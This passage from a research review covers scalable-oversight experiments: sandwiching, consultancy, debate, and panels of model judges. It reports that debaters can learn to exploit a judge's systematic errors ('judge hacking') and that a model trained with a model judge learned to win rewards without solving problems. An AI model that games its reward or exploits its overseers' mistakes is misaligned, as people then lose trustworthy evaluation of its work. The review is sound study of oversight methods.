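Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the assistant. On the MMLU exam questions, however, people who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original trial and in a replication.

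Much of the success may come from a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the assistant's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the assistant gets 65 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and doesn't know. The person alone would score about 55. With the simpler strategy, the person would get the 40 known questions right and 39 of the other 60, for a total of 79. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person never judged whether the assistant's answers were sound.

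The advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows, because the strategy then scores the same as the assistant. Harder questions may also have had longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say only that the strategy likely contributed to the earlier result, and that their own failures to find a benefit apply to the simple methods they tested.

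If this explanation is right, replacing the people in this experiment with an equally accurate small model might eliminate much of the improvement. People know some things that a language model doesn't, but a small model trained on much the same text as a larger one may know very little that the larger one doesn't.

### Do small models show the same bias?

No study here tests small models on the questions from Recchia and colleagues, so there is no direct comparison. Indirect evidence suggests that models can be at least as deferential as people.

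Kenton and colleagues ran a version of consultancy in which the consultant argued for the answer it believed. Their model judges were as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones, but the people who talked to GPT-3.5 resisted wrong answers somewhat more than right ones. The tasks and the consultants also differed, so this may not reflect a general difference between people and models.

In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate made model judges considerably better at resisting a wrong answer, but slightly less accurate when the answer was right. Arguments for both sides also helped people in Recchia's experiment when the model was wrong, so human and model judges seem to respond alike in this respect.

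Evidence about confirmation bias is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B held on to an induced false belief far more stubbornly than people held on to a false belief of their own, and it became more confident over time. The model had been told to hold its belief, so this may not be an extreme form of the human bias, even though it looks like one. A better test would use false beliefs that a small model acquired in training and that some people share, and give both the same evidence against them.

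### Errors that debaters can exploit

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) on debaters that exploit a judge's systematic errors, which they call judge hacking. They argue that judge hacking could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might prevent this because its members would not all share the same weakness.

Voting did not correct a shared false belief in the panels that Carro and colleagues tested. Majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 95% of the time after a debate when two of the three had been induced to hold the true belief, but 12% of the time when two had been induced to hold the false one. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate overall. Discussion among seven judges improved accuracy when they were based on different models and had different personas, but not when they were copies of one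 model. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the different models, the different personas or both.

Debaters must learn from their judge to truly exploit it, and in most of the experiments above they didn't. A change of judge could matter most during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, a model judge supplied the rewards for training on mathematics problems. A single model trained this way learned to win rewards without solving the problems correctly, and training two models to debate each other reduced this behavior. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters trained with a weaker model judge gave more accurate answers and still learned to exploit that judge. Both experiments used model judges, so neither shows whether debate would also stop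 a trained system from exploiting people's mistakes.
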